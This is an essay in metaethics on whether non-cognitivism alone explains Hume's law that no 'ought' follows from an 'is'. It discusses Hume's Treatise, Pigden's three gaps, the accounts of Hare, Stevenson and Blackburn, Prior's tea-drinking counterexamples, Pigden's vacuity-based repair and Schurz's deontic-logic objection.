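# Does Only Non-Cognitivism Explain Why No "Ought" Follows from an "Is"?

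## Hume's law and the three gaps between facts and values

Hume's law is the thesis that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only say what is. It comes from a paragraph in David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Suppose a factory empties mercury into a river and the mercury makes people ill. According to the law, it does not follow that the factory ought to stop. That conclusion needs a further premise, for instance that nobody ought to make other people ill, and this premise already contains an "ought".

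Hume's law belongs to metaethics, the part of philosophy that asks what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. Non-cognitivists think the law holds because moral judgements are attitudes, plans or prescriptions, and no attitude or command follows logically from a list of facts. Their rivals either explain the law while treating moral judgements as beliefs, or deny one version of it. The slogan "no ought from an is" covers more than one claim, so judging between these views requires knowing which claims need explaining.

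### What Hume wrote

The paragraph ends section 3.1.1 of the *Treatise* (*Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume Texts Online). Most of the section attacks moralists who thought that reason could discover right and wrong, perhaps with the certainty of geometry. Hume argues that morals move people to act, that reason alone never does, and that morals therefore cannot come from reason. He also gives the example of a sapling that grows up under its parent oak and finally kills it. The sapling stands in the same relations to the oak as a child who murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling, so the guilt cannot lie in those relations. Hume argues that it cannot lie in some further fact about the crime either. He writes that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no vice until you look into your own breast and find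 a feeling of disapproval.

Hume adds his remark about "is" and "ought" only after this, saying he cannot resist making it. In every system of morality he has met, the author reasons for a while in the ordinary way, proving that God exists or commenting on human affairs, and then suddenly every sentence contains an "ought". Because the new word "expresses some new relation or affirmation", Hume thinks the author should explain how this relation can be deduced from others that are entirely different from it, which "seems altogether inconceivable". He is confident that attention to this point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality".

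Hume claims a lot for a small observation. Charles Pigden of the University of Otago, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, explains this by the opponents Hume had in mind. The orthodox view at the time was that people could prove moral truths from self-evident axioms. Hume believed he had already shown that no substantial moral claim is self-evident. His remark about "ought" rules out the alternative that Hobbes, Spinoza and Locke had suggested, which was to prove moral truths from self-evident claims that were not moral.

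### Why scholars disagree about the paragraph

Hume asks for an explanation of the step from "is" to "ought" and says that it *seems* inconceivable, but he never flatly states the law. In 1959 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre took this wording literally and pointed out that Hume takes such steps himself. Hume argues, for example, that the "monkish virtues" of fasting, celibacy and self-denial are vices because they are harmful or disagreeable to the people who have them and to others. On MacIntyre's reading, Hume is only challenging other moralists to explain a step that he knows how to take.

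Qu replies in *Laying Down Hume's Law* that asking a system's author to fill in a missing step does not subvert the system. Hume issues a very similar challenge about induction, the inference from past cases to future ones, and there he plainly thinks that nobody can meet it. Qu also supplies an unstated premise for the argument about the monkish virtues, that whatever is harmful and disagreeable in this way is a vice. That premise is itself moral, so the argument derives an "ought" from another "ought".

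Most twentieth-century readers found a law in the paragraph, which R. M. Hare, a prescriptivist, and others called "Hume's Law", but they have disagreed about its scope. Pigden holds that Hume was making a point about strict logical proof. In his introduction to *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, he notes that Hume speaks here of the "copulations" of propositions, a technical term from the logic of the time. Everywhere else in Hume, according to Pigden, the word means sex. Logicians of the period also assumed that the premises of a valid argument already contain its conclusion, which would explain why Hume sees no need to argue for his claim.

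Qu thinks the ban is wider and covers probable reasoning too. In the eighteenth century "deduction" commonly meant argument of any kind, and Hume describes his own experimental method as "deducing general maxims from a comparison of particular instances". Hume also concludes from his remark that reason does not perceive vice and virtue. Since reason for him includes probable reasoning, a ban on strict proofs alone would not support that conclusion. Pigden replies that a merely probable argument from "is" to "ought" would not have struck Hume as inconceivable. This reply is weak because, as Qu observes, a probable inference can be inconceivable too, such as inferring that Jill is probably a doctor from the premise that two and two make four. Qu has the stronger evidence, at least on the meaning of "deduction".

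The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* describes a softer reading, in which Hume is discussing how people first acquire the ideas of virtue and vice. On this reading, reason alone cannot supply those ideas, because someone has to feel approval or disapproval first. Once people have the ideas, however, they may infer moral conclusions from facts about what spectators feel.

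Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, argues that Hume's case rests on a theory of mind in which an idea is about whatever it both comes from and resembles, so that reasoning amounts to something like comparing mental pictures. On this theory, the idea of vice in the murder example must come from the observer's feeling, because nothing in the killing resembles the felt repugnance in that idea. Hardly anyone now accepts the theory. Millgram suggests that if philosophers inherited the law from Hume on the strength of these arguments, they should reconsider who bears the burden of proof. This is a good reason not to cite Hume as an authority, but it weakens the law itself less, because the law's logical version has a modern defence that doesn't rely on mental pictures.

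### The logical gap

Whatever Hume intended, three separate theses are now named after him. In *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, Pigden calls them the logical, semantic and ontological autonomy of ethics. Plainer names are the logical, conceptual and metaphysical gaps.

The logical gap is the thesis that moral conclusions are not formal logical consequences of non-moral premises. A conclusion is a formal logical consequence of some premises if no reinterpretation of the non-logical words makes the premises true and the conclusion false. Logical words, such as "not", "and" and "every", keep their usual meaning.

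Pigden's example is the hedgehog. Take the argument "A small spiny animal is asleep in the garden, therefore a hedgehog is asleep in the garden", and let "hedgehog" mean *tiger*. The premise can still be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is not logically valid, and adding more facts about spines and diet will not help as long as the word "hedgehog" stays out of the premises. Yet no zoologist infers that a deep divide separates hedgehogs from the other animals. The logical version of Hume's law puts "ought" in the same position as "hedgehog", and by itself it tells us no more about morality than about hedgehogs. (The thesis needs a small repair, because the logician Arthur Prior found valid arguments that smuggle an idle "ought" into the conclusion.)

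### The conceptual gap

The argument "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" is not logically valid by this test either. Pigden compares it with "Obama is a Democrat, therefore Obama has no trousers", which has the same form, a true premise and a false conclusion. Still, anyone who understands the word "bachelor" can infer from the premise that Fritz has no wife. This inference depends on the meaning of the word, and the argument becomes logically valid if we add the premise that a bachelor is a man who has no wife.

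An analytic bridge principle is a statement, true by meaning alone, that connects a non-moral description with a moral one. The conceptual gap is the thesis that no such principles exist. The philosopher G. E. Moore made this thesis famous in the early twentieth century by arguing that nobody can define "good" in other terms.

Fritz shows that the logical gap does not imply the conceptual gap. Logic alone does not take us from "He is a bachelor" to "He has no wife", but the meaning of "bachelor" does, so there is a logical gap without a conceptual one. The same could be true of "ought". Proving the logical version of Hume's law therefore does not by itself give any reason to think that moral words lack definitions in non-moral terms.

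### The metaphysical gap

The metaphysical gap is the thesis that moral properties are not identical with natural properties, which are roughly those that the sciences and ordinary observation deal with. The thesis concerns what exists, regardless of what our words mean.

"Water" and "H2O" have different meanings. People used the word "water" competently for centuries without any notion of hydrogen, and chemists had to discover what water was because nobody could have found it out by reflecting on the concept. Yet water is H2O. Two expressions with different meanings can therefore refer to the same thing, and presumably this can happen with goodness too. So the conceptual gap does not imply the metaphysical gap. The analogy establishes only a possibility. It gives no reason to believe that goodness is a natural property, or that any inquiry could show this as chemistry did for water.

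Three philosophers could all accept that an act is wrong exactly when it produces less happiness than some other act open to the agent, and still disagree about the gaps. The first might take this as a definition of "wrong", and so accept the logical gap but deny the conceptual one. The second might take it as a discovery about what wrongness is, like the discovery that water is H2O, and so accept the conceptual gap but deny the metaphysical one. The third might hold that wrongness is a property distinct from the lost happiness, though the two always occur together, and so accept all three gaps.

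One of the reverse implications holds, given an extra assumption. If moral properties are not natural properties, and if moral language is in good order and reflects this, then no moral word can be synonymous with a natural description. The conceptual gap does not, however, help to establish the logical gap. Pigden points out that the principle that logic never yields new subject matter is enough on its own, since it produces a logical gap for "hedgehog" and "bachelor" as readily as for "ought", whether or not there is a conceptual gap as well.

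### Hume's own definition of virtue

Pigden argues that Hume, unlike Moore, did not deny that moral words have non-moral definitions, although many textbooks attribute this denial to both. His evidence comes from Hume's later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), where Hume says that his hypothesis defines virtue as "whatever mental action or quality gives to a spectator the pleasing sentiment of approbation". In the *Treatise*, Hume similarly says that we say we are under an obligation to do something when its neglect displeases us in a certain manner. If these are definitions, they are analytic bridge principles, so facts about what a suitable spectator would approve of entail conclusions about virtue by meaning, if not by logic.

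Pigden adds that Hume's method requires the definition. Hume then asks, as "a plain matter of fact", which qualities win this approval, and answers that they are those useful or agreeable to their possessor or to others. He can learn about virtue this way only if he has already settled that virtue is what wins approval, and he could hardly have found that out by the same inquiry.

Qu has to resist this, because such a definition would license inferences that he thinks Hume forbids. He argues that to "define" a word could simply mean to explain what it signified, without stating an exact equivalence, and that Hume presents his study of virtue as empirical and admits some diffidence about it. But most of this evidence concerns the principle that virtues are useful or agreeable qualities, which Pigden agrees is empirical. Pigden takes a different principle to be analytic, one that connects virtue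 with approval, and Qu allows in a note that a principle of that sort is a more plausible candidate. Pigden's argument seems stronger here. He concludes that Hume asserted the logical gap and nothing stronger. Qu's point about probable arguments still counts against the "nothing stronger", but it is hard to believe that Hume meant to assert a conceptual gap when he offers definitions that cross it.

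### The positions and their names

Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs and can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that they are attitudes, plans or prescriptions, and do not describe moral facts. The distinction is easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* explains that a person can express dislike by saying "I dislike this", which is a report that can be true or false, or by booing, which is neither true nor false. Non-cognitivists compare moral judgements to booing.

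Hume can be cited for both sides. When he writes that in calling an action vicious you mean only that you have a feeling of blame, he seems to treat the judgment as a report of that feeling. In the next section of the *Treatise*, *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense* (Hume Texts Online), he calls morality "more properly felt than judg'd of", which sounds more like expressing a feeling, as "boo" does.

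Cognitivists divide further into realists, who believe that some moral judgements are true, and error theorists, who believe that moral judgements are attempts to state facts that all fail, since nothing is really right or wrong. Among realists, naturalists think that natural facts are enough to make moral judgements true, while non-naturalists think that some moral or more broadly normative truths (truths about what people have reason to do or believe) are not about natural properties.

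Three more terms concern motivation. Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act right is necessarily motivated to do it. Weaker versions add conditions, such as that the person is rational. Qu reads Hume along these lines, so that a sociopath who repeats that murder is wrong as flatly as one might remark that the floor is creaky is not making a moral evaluation. Motivational externalists hold that a person can sincerely judge an act right without being motivated to do it. The Humean theory of motivation is that no belief of any kind moves anyone to act without a desire. It derives from Hume's doctrine that reason alone can never be a motive to the will.

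The table sets out the rival views on the three gaps. Derek Parfit and David Enoch are recent defenders of non-naturalism. Cornell realists are naturalists who take the water analogy seriously, and analytic naturalists believe that moral words can be defined in non-moral terms.

| View | Logical gap | Conceptual gap | Metaphysical gap | Its explanation in one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitivism | Accepts | Accepts | Does not arise: there are no moral properties to identify with anything | Moral judgements express attitudes or prescriptions, and descriptions of fact do not entail these |
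| Logic alone (Pigden) | Accepts | Leaves open | Leaves open | No non-logical word can do real work in a valid conclusion unless it appears in the premises |
| Moore's non-naturalism | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | "Good" stands for a simple, non-natural property, so nobody can define it |
| Parfit's and Enoch's non-naturalism | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Normative truths are of a different kind from truths about natural properties |
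| Cornell realism | Accepts | Accepts | Denies | Moral and natural terms differ in meaning but can pick out the same properties |
| Analytic naturalism | Accepts | Denies | Denies | Logic alone does not reach an "ought", but logic together with the meanings of moral words does |

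## The non-cognitivist explanation

Non-cognitivists have a short explanation of Hume's law. A chemist could list every fact about a polluted river without disapproving of anything or giving anyone an order. If an "ought" statement expresses disapproval or gives an order, it is unsurprising that none follows from the chemist's list.

Many mid-twentieth-century philosophers went further and treated Hume's law as evidence for non-cognitivism. That inference is harder to defend. The chemist's list shows that we should expect the law to hold if non-cognitivism is true, but not that accepting the law gives anyone a reason to become a non-cognitivist.

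### Snare's puzzle

Frank Snare read Hume as a non-cognitivist but could not see how Hume's law was supposed to support that view. Pigden's *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose* sets out the difficulty, which Snare raised in 1991. Hume's law follows from non-cognitivism, but non-cognitivism does not follow from the law. There is a logical gap for "hedgehog" too, and nobody infers that this word expresses an attitude. Snare thought that if Hume meant his remark as a separate argument for non-cognitivism, it was "particularly question-begging", because Hume would have to assume that "ought" adds something of an entirely new kind, which is the point in dispute.

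Even the step from non-cognitivism to Hume's law needs a second premise. Pigden supplies the conservativeness of logic, in its traditional form that you cannot get out of a valid argument what you have not put in:

1. A valid argument cannot introduce, in its conclusion, a new kind of claim that its premises lack.
2. Moral words always introduce a new kind of claim, because moral judgements express emotions or prescribe actions and do not state facts.
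3. Therefore no moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises.

Pigden gives a shorter argument elsewhere. In a valid argument, if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A command or a cheer is neither true nor false, so it cannot be the conclusion of a valid argument. But by this reasoning, an "ought" could not follow even from another "ought". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics* traces the problem to Jørgen Jørgensen, who pointed out in the 1930s that some arguments containing commands look valid. From "Keep your promises" and "This is one of your promises", it seems to follow that you should keep this one. A non-cognitivist who accepts such arguments needs an account of validity that does not depend on truth. She then can't use the lack of truth values to explain why arguments from "is" to "ought" fail. The longer argument, from the conservativeness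 of logic, avoids this problem because it allows an "ought" in the conclusion when there is one in the premises.

Pigden rejects the suggestion that non-cognitivists defended Hume's law only to protect their own theory. They did have good reason to protect it, because if somebody derived an "ought" from an "is", either logic would not be conservative or non-cognitivism would be false, and most philosophers would sooner give up non-cognitivism. But Pigden thinks this reading doesn't fit their confident tone. They treated the law as a "forward base" for attacking their opponents.

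### An inference to the best explanation

Pigden's own answer is that non-cognitivists are reasoning from a fact to its best explanation. Someone who sees wet streets in the morning concludes that it rained overnight. Wet streets do not entail rain, because a water main could have burst, but they are evidence of rain if rain explains them better than anything else does. In the same way, Hume's law could support non-cognitivism without entailing it.

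Pigden's general version, which any non-cognitivist can use, goes like this:

1. No moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises.
2. The best explanation of this is that logic is conservative and that moral judgements are fundamentally different from non-moral propositions, because they express emotions, prescribe actions or do something else of that sort.
3. Therefore, probably, moral judgements are fundamentally different in this way.

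The phrase "something else of that sort" is a placeholder that each non-cognitivist can replace with a preferred theory. This makes the argument flexible, but it also means that no one can use Hume's law to choose between emotivism, prescriptivism and the other theories that could replace the phrase.

Hare and Antony Flew, a British philosopher who wrote a good deal about Hume, both seem to have reasoned this way, though neither set out the argument in numbered steps. Flew called Hume's law "a simple but vastly important logical truth" and presented it as a consequence of "Hume's fundamental insight about values", which is that describing things differs in kind from "engaged preferring or practical prescribing". If this insight explains Hume's law, the law is some evidence for it.

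Hare had a more exact explanation to offer. Hare, in *The Language of Morals* (1952), argues that no imperative conclusion can validly follow from premises that contain no imperative. He allows an exception for hypothetical imperatives, such as "If you want to catch the last train, leave now". Their content is really that of a statement already implicit in the premises, in this case about how long it takes to reach the station. Hare calls his rule the basis of "Hume's celebrated observation". Behind the rule he puts the conservativeness of logic, a principle "now widely regarded as true by definition". (He credits it to "Wittgenstein and others", although it is centuries older.)

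The rule about imperatives explains Hume's law only if moral judgements are connected to imperatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* points out that Hare called moral judgements prescriptive but never said that they *are* imperatives. He defined a prescriptive statement as one that entails at least one imperative, with the help of factual statements if necessary. For example, "Anna ought to repay the loan" entails "Let Anna repay the loan". If some set of facts entailed that Anna ought to repay the loan, it would therefore entail the imperative too. Hare's rule forbids this, so no set of facts entails the "ought".

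Pigden turns this into a specific version of the argument, which only prescriptivists can use:

1. No moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises.
2. The best explanation of this is that no imperative follows from premises without an imperative, and that moral judgements typically contain an imperative element.
3. Therefore, probably, moral judgements typically contain an imperative element.

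For a prescriptivist, this version improves on the general one because it does not depend on the vague metaphor of premises "containing" their conclusion. Pigden derives Hare's rule from an account of what it is to obey. Roughly, one order follows from others if it is possible to obey the others, but not without obeying it too. Nobody can obey a list of facts, so no order follows from one. Emotivists have no comparable rule for cheers and boos.

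The non-cognitivist explanation depends on the premise that every "ought" entails an imperative, and this is its weak point. Hare thought that to assent sincerely to an imperative is to have an overriding desire that someone carry it out. Yet people often seem to believe they ought to do something that they have no intention of doing. Hare replied that such people may be psychologically incapable of acting, or may be using "ought" in a weakened sense. These replies cover some cases, but someone who finds them strained in others will not accept the premise.

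### What non-cognitivism adds to logic

The discussion so far has been about how to explain the logical version of Hume's law. Non-cognitivists have more to offer on the conceptual version, because they can say why "ought", unlike "hedgehog", has no definition in descriptive terms.

The emotivist C. L. Stevenson objected to defining moral words as descriptions of people's attitudes. If "torture is wrong" meant "I disapprove of torture", the speaker could settle the question by introspection. If it meant that most people disapprove of torture, a popular vote would settle it. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains, Stevenson objected that such definitions turn ethical questions into questions for psychology or sociology. He also objected that the first definition can't account for moral disagreement. If Jones says that lying is wrong and Smith says that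 it isn't, then on that definition Jones reports that he disapproves of lying and Smith reports that he doesn't, and both reports can be true.

Stevenson concluded that "wrong" has emotive meaning, which comes from its use to express or arouse feelings. If he was right, this explains why there are no analytic bridge principles. A description of an act, however detailed, leaves out the disapproval that "wrong" expresses. Describing the disapproval as well only brings back the problem about Jones and Smith.

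This seems to be the best case for non-cognitivism. It explains a respect in which "ought" differs from "hedgehog", and it requires only that people have attitudes and express them. Moore could also explain why "good" has no definition, but only by positing a simple, non-natural property. A. J. Ayer, a logical positivist, rejected properties that no observation could verify, and his emotivism let him do without them.

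However, the conceptual version of Hume's law is much less secure than the logical one. If anybody produced an analytic bridge principle between the moral and the non-moral, non-cognitivism would be false. Pigden assumes that nobody has yet demonstrated one, which leaves open whether one exists. Non-cognitivists who want to use the conceptual gap as evidence must therefore argue for it without presupposing their theory. Stevenson's two objections are a start, but they count mainly against definitions in terms of what people actually feel, and there are other definitions, such as Hume's own in terms of a suitable spectator.

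### When expressivists call moral judgements true

Ayer and Stevenson claimed both that moral sentences have no truth conditions and that the states of mind they express are not beliefs. Peter Geach showed that theories like theirs have trouble with ordinary reasoning. One example is this argument: lying is wrong; if lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong; therefore getting your little brother to lie is wrong. According to Ayer, "lying is wrong" amounts to "Lying!!", where the exclamation marks show a special kind of disapproval. But a person can accept the second premise without disapproving of lying. So on Ayer's theory "lying is wrong" seems to mean different things in the two premises, which would make a plainly valid argument depend on an ambiguity.

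Partly in response, later non-cognitivists such as Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard became expressivists. They hold that a moral sentence gets its meaning from the state of mind it expresses. For Blackburn, that state is approval or disapproval, and for Gibbard it is something like a plan to act in a certain way. In *Expressivism*, van Roojen (2015) describes this view as a development of emotivism that also aims to vindicate everyday moral practice. For example, expressivists want to be able to say, as people ordinarily do, that it is true that racism is wrong.

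They do this by adopting minimalism about truth. On this view, "Stealing is wrong" is true if and only if stealing is wrong, and that is all there is to know about what "true" means. Adding "that's true" to a moral judgement only repeats the judgement. Akhlaghi (2023), in *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, shows how the same treatment extends to other words. A sentence expresses a belief if it is capable of being true, stealing has the property of wrongness if "Stealing is wrong" is true, and so on.

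Simpson (2017), in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*, reports that Blackburn accepts moral truths, moral beliefs, and moral facts that are independent of anyone's mind. Blackburn has even written "I agree to all these claims" about the three theses by which the Cornell realist Richard Boyd defines moral realism.

After this, Blackburn cannot explain Hume's law by saying that moral judgements lack truth values or do not state facts. Nor can he dismiss the metaphysical gap by saying that there are no moral properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines non-cognitivism more carefully, as the view that moral statements are not true or false "in any substantial sense". But Akhlaghi points out that many minimalists think there *is* no more substantial sense of "true", so they can hardly use one to state what makes their view distinctive.

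The explanation must therefore rest on the state of mind that a moral judgement expresses. James Dreier, who introduced the problem in 2004, suggested asking what making a moral judgement consists in. If Judith believes that knowledge is good in itself, then according to Dreier a realist has to mention goodness to explain what her belief is, while an expressivist can describe it entirely by its effects on her feelings and behaviour. Simpson thinks this is nearly right. He would replace goodness with representation, because error theorists also regard moral judgements as attempts to represent the world, though they believe nothing is really good. An expressivist can then agree that Judith represents knowledge as good, but deny that this is why her judgement means what it does.

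An expressivist can explain Hume's law by starting from Blackburn's answer to Geach. Suppose someone disapproves of lying, and is committed to disapproving of getting her little brother to lie if she disapproves of lying. If she does not disapprove of getting him to lie, she has what Blackburn called a "fractured sensibility". Her attitudes do not fit together, and on Blackburn's account this is what makes the argument about the little brother valid. But someone who knows every fact about how often people lie and how much harm it does might still feel no disapproval. She may be callous, but an expressivist can say that her factual beliefs do not conflict with her lack of disapproval, so no "ought" follows from them.

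This explanation needs no claim about truth values, but it assumes that factual beliefs never rationally require a moral attitude. A cognitivist may well object that this assumption is just Hume's law restated in psychological terms. To avoid circularity, expressivists need a separate reason to think that beliefs and attitudes are independent in this way. The usual one is the argument from motivation, which Pigden, in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, also reconstructs as an inference to the best explanation. So once expressivists accept minimalism, Hume's law by itself gives them little support, and their case rests mostly on their account of beliefs and attitudes.

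Expressivists also have to explain the law for negative moral conclusions. Facts alone do not logically entail that lying is not wrong, any more than they entail that it is wrong. Expressivists therefore need to say which attitude "lying is not wrong" expresses. Approval is too strong, because many people think lying is permissible without favouring it, and a mere lack of disapproval is too weak, because someone who has never thought about lying also lacks disapproval. Until expressivists identify the attitude, they cannot show that a person could have all the factual beliefs and coherently lack it.

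Some philosophers doubt that expressivism is still a distinct view. Golub, in *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism*, questions whether realists and expressivists differ over how to explain moral meaning. Akhlaghi argues that if expressivists adopt minimalism and realists do not, nobody can draw the line between them in terms that both sides accept. If the two views were the same, Hume's law could not favour one over the other. But Akhlaghi's standard seems stricter than the present question requires. Expressivists need only explain what Judith's judgement is without treating it as a representation, and Simpson gives a fair account of how they could. He leaves aside whether expressivism also keeps its claimed advantages over realism, which he considers a much harder problem.

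### How the inference can fail

Cognitivists have made three kinds of objection to the inference from Hume's law to non-cognitivism. The same kinds of objection can be made to inferring rain from wet streets. That inference fails if the streets are in fact dry. It also fails if a street-cleaning lorry comes past at six every morning, since rain is then not needed to explain the water, or if rain would have soaked the parked cars too and they are dry.

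Some philosophers reject the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". Prior's arguments, in which the "ought" in the conclusion is vacuous, are counterexamples to the logical version as people usually state it, so non-cognitivists have to start from a repaired version. Analytic naturalists do not dispute the logical version but reject the conceptual one. If moral words have non-moral definitions, there is no conceptual gap to explain, and non-cognitivism is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hume's law among the theses that cognitivist theories reject, on the ground that some of these theories erase the distinction between normative and descriptive sentences. This is wrong about cognitivists in general, since even an analytic naturalist can accept the logical version.

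Other cognitivists accept that no "ought" follows from an "is" but explain it differently. Pigden argues that the conservativeness of logic explains the logical version without non-cognitivism. For the conceptual version, Cornell realists can point to "water" and "H2O", which differ in meaning without requiring a special kind of judgement. Non-naturalists believe in an extra class of truths, so they cannot claim that their explanation assumes less than the non-cognitivist one, and they need some other reason to prefer it. Non-cognitivists can also cite Blackburn's argument that realists cannot explain supervenience.

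Finally, an explanation may rule out arguments that are valid. Hare's explanation is the most vulnerable to this objection because he ties "ought" so closely to imperatives. If an "ought" always brings an imperative with it, then no valid argument can have purely factual premises and a conclusion with any "ought" content, even vacuous content. Prior's examples look like valid arguments of this kind, and Pigden concludes that they refute prescriptivism.

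## The explanation from logic alone

Arthur Prior, a logician from New Zealand, defended Hume's law in a book in 1949 and gave it up in 1960. He had found short, plainly valid arguments that seem to lead from facts to an "ought". Philosophers who wanted to keep the logical version of the law had to restate it, and several proved their restated versions. None of these proofs depends on whether moral judgements are beliefs or attitudes. If logic alone explains the logical gap between "is" and "ought", non-cognitivists cannot use that gap as evidence for their view.

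### Prior's dilemma

Prior's best-known argument, slightly simplified, goes like this:

1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

An "either ... or" statement is true if at least one of its halves is true. The premise guarantees the first half, so the argument is valid. If the conclusion is moral, Prior has derived it from a non-moral premise, and the logical version of Hume's law is false.

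It is tempting to reply that the conclusion isn't really moral, since it is true simply because the English drink tea. But Prior has a second argument:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Either tea-drinking is common in England, or else all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, even though its first premise is false, and its conclusion is certainly moral. If the "either ... or" statement is not moral, neither premise is moral, and again a moral conclusion follows from non-moral premises. So Hume's law seems to fail however we classify that statement.

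Prior had other examples. If there is no man over twenty feet tall, then there is no man over twenty feet tall who ought to sit in an ordinary chair. If undertakers are church officers, then undertakers ought to be reverent if church officers ought to be.

One could try to save the law by limiting it to simple conclusions, such as "Jane ought to leave". Singer (2015) objects in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap* that this leaves out too much. "Either Jane ought to eat tomato soup or Ange ought to buy garlic bread" is not a simple conclusion, but it would be astonishing if somebody derived it from facts alone. Another worry, which goes back to MacIntyre, is that a restriction designed to exclude the known counterexamples gives no reason to expect there are no others, so a good repair should follow from something more general.

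### Pigden's repair

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, found the general principle by replacing the moral claims in Prior's arguments with claims about hedgehogs. If tea-drinking is common in England, then either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. If there is no man over twenty feet tall, then there is no man over twenty feet tall who is a hedgehog. These arguments are as valid as Prior's, and they seem to reach conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them. So Prior's examples are counterexamples to the conservativeness of logic in general. If we can repair that principle, we can repair Hume's law too.

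The repair uses a notion that Pigden adapted from the philosopher W. V. Quine. A word occurs *vacuously* in the conclusion of a valid argument if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. The repaired principle is that a non-logical word occurs non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it appears in the premises.

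In the first tea argument, we can replace "ought to be shot" with "ought not to be shot" or "are hedgehogs", and the conclusion still follows. The "ought" is therefore vacuous, and the argument doesn't violate the repaired law. In the second tea argument, the "ought" already appears in a premise, so the law doesn't forbid it in the conclusion. Vacuity is relative to an argument, so the "ought" in the "either ... or" statement can be vacuous when the statement is the conclusion of one argument but not when it is a premise of another. This undermines Prior's assumption that the statement must be moral in both arguments or in neither.

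Prior came close to this solution. He noticed that the "ought" was replaceable in the tea and chair examples but thought that the undertaker example was different, because he replaced one "ought" at a time. Replacing only the second gives "If church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers are hedgehogs", which doesn't follow from the fact that undertakers are church officers. Pigden argues that we should replace every occurrence at once, which gives "If church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs", and this does follow. Otherwise we could not even call "raining" idle in "If it is raining, it is raining", although that sentence is true whatever word we put in both places.

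The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a valid argument has "hedgehog" in its conclusion but not in its premises, and that the word is not vacuous there, so that putting some other word, say "tiger", in its place would make the argument invalid. Then under some interpretation of the words, the premises are true and the conclusion about tigers is false. Now keep that interpretation but let "hedgehog" mean whatever "tiger" means in it. The premises are still true, because they don't contain "hedgehog". But the original conclusion now means the same as the conclusion about tigers, so it is false. The original argument therefore has true premises and a false conclusion under this interpretation, which contradicts the supposition that it is valid.

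The same proof works if we replace "hedgehog" with "ought", so no non-vacuous "ought" follows from premises without an "ought". Pigden also cites a more general proof by the logician Lloyd Humberstone, which covers words of any grammatical type. The only important condition is that the word is not a logical one, since the proof works by changing what the word means.

### Why non-cognitivism becomes unnecessary

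Non-cognitivists explained Hume's law by combining the conservativeness of logic with the claim that moral judgements differ in kind from statements of fact. Pigden points out that conservativeness alone implies the law, just as it implies the same kind of gap for "hedgehog". The claim about moral judgements may still be true, but the logical gap is no reason to believe it.

If the explanation is this simple, it is puzzling that so many good philosophers thought the gap showed something special about ethics. Pigden blames verificationism, the doctrine that the meaning of a statement lies in the observations that would confirm it. If verificationism were true, enough statements about what someone sees and feels would entail that there is a hedgehog in front of them. Ordinary factual words would then have no gap, and moral words would be the exception. Hare, who had verificationist leanings,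 concluded that moral judgements must be different in kind from factual ones. Philippa Foot, a critic of Hare's, denied that there was a gap, because she held that nobody can decide for himself what counts as evidence of wrongness, any more than he can decide what counts as evidence of a brain tumour. Both assumed that a gap would show a difference in kind, which is plausible only if no other words have one. Pigden's diagnosis is convincing for Hare and Foot, though it is hard to know how many others it fits.

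Hare's explanation needs a separate reply because it relies on a rule about imperatives, not on conservativeness. Hare says that no imperative follows from premises without an imperative, and that an "ought" always contains an imperative. Pigden objects that this would make Prior's arguments invalid. If "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" contains the order "Shoot all New Zealanders!", then the conclusion of the first tea argument contains something like "Either tea-drinking is common in England or shoot all New Zealanders!" This amounts to "If tea-drinking is not common in England, shoot all New Zealanders!", which people could obey or disobey if the English gave up tea. It is therefore an imperative, and by Hare's rule it cannot follow from a fact about tea. But Prior's conclusion does follow, so Pigden, who keeps Hare's rule, concludes that "ought" statements do not in general contain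 imperatives.

A prescriptivist could answer by weakening the rule so that it forbids only non-vacuous imperative conclusions, which would make Prior's arguments harmless. But the weakened rule seems to be conservativeness applied to imperatives, and conservativeness already explains Hume's law without imperatives. So the prescriptivist's explanation seems either to imply something false or to be unnecessary.

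### Is "ought" a logical word?

Gerhard Schurz, in *The Is-Ought Problem* (1997), rejects the condition this argument depends on. Pigden reports that Schurz treats "ought" as a logical operator, a word that attaches to whole sentences and has fixed rules, as "not" does. The rules come from deontic logic, the logic of obligation, which the philosopher G. H. von Wright developed in 1951. One common rule is that nothing both ought to happen and ought not to happen.

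If this rule is a truth of logic, it follows from any premises at all, including purely factual ones. The "ought" in it is not vacuous, because replacing it with "possibly" makes the rule false. It can be possible that it will rain and also possible that it won't. So if deontic logic is really logic, a non-vacuous "ought" does follow from an "is", and Pigden's version of the law is false.

Schurz proves a different version. If a conclusion containing "ought" follows from consistent premises without an "ought", it still follows when we replace the descriptive words that the "ought" governs with any others of the same type. In the first tea argument, for example, we can replace "shot" with "pampered". Facts alone therefore never support doing one thing rather than its opposite. Pigden gives a made-up example. Suppose the facts entailed that if power necessarily corrupts, we ought to eschew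 power. By Schurz's theorem, they would also entail that if power necessarily corrupts, we ought *not* to eschew power.

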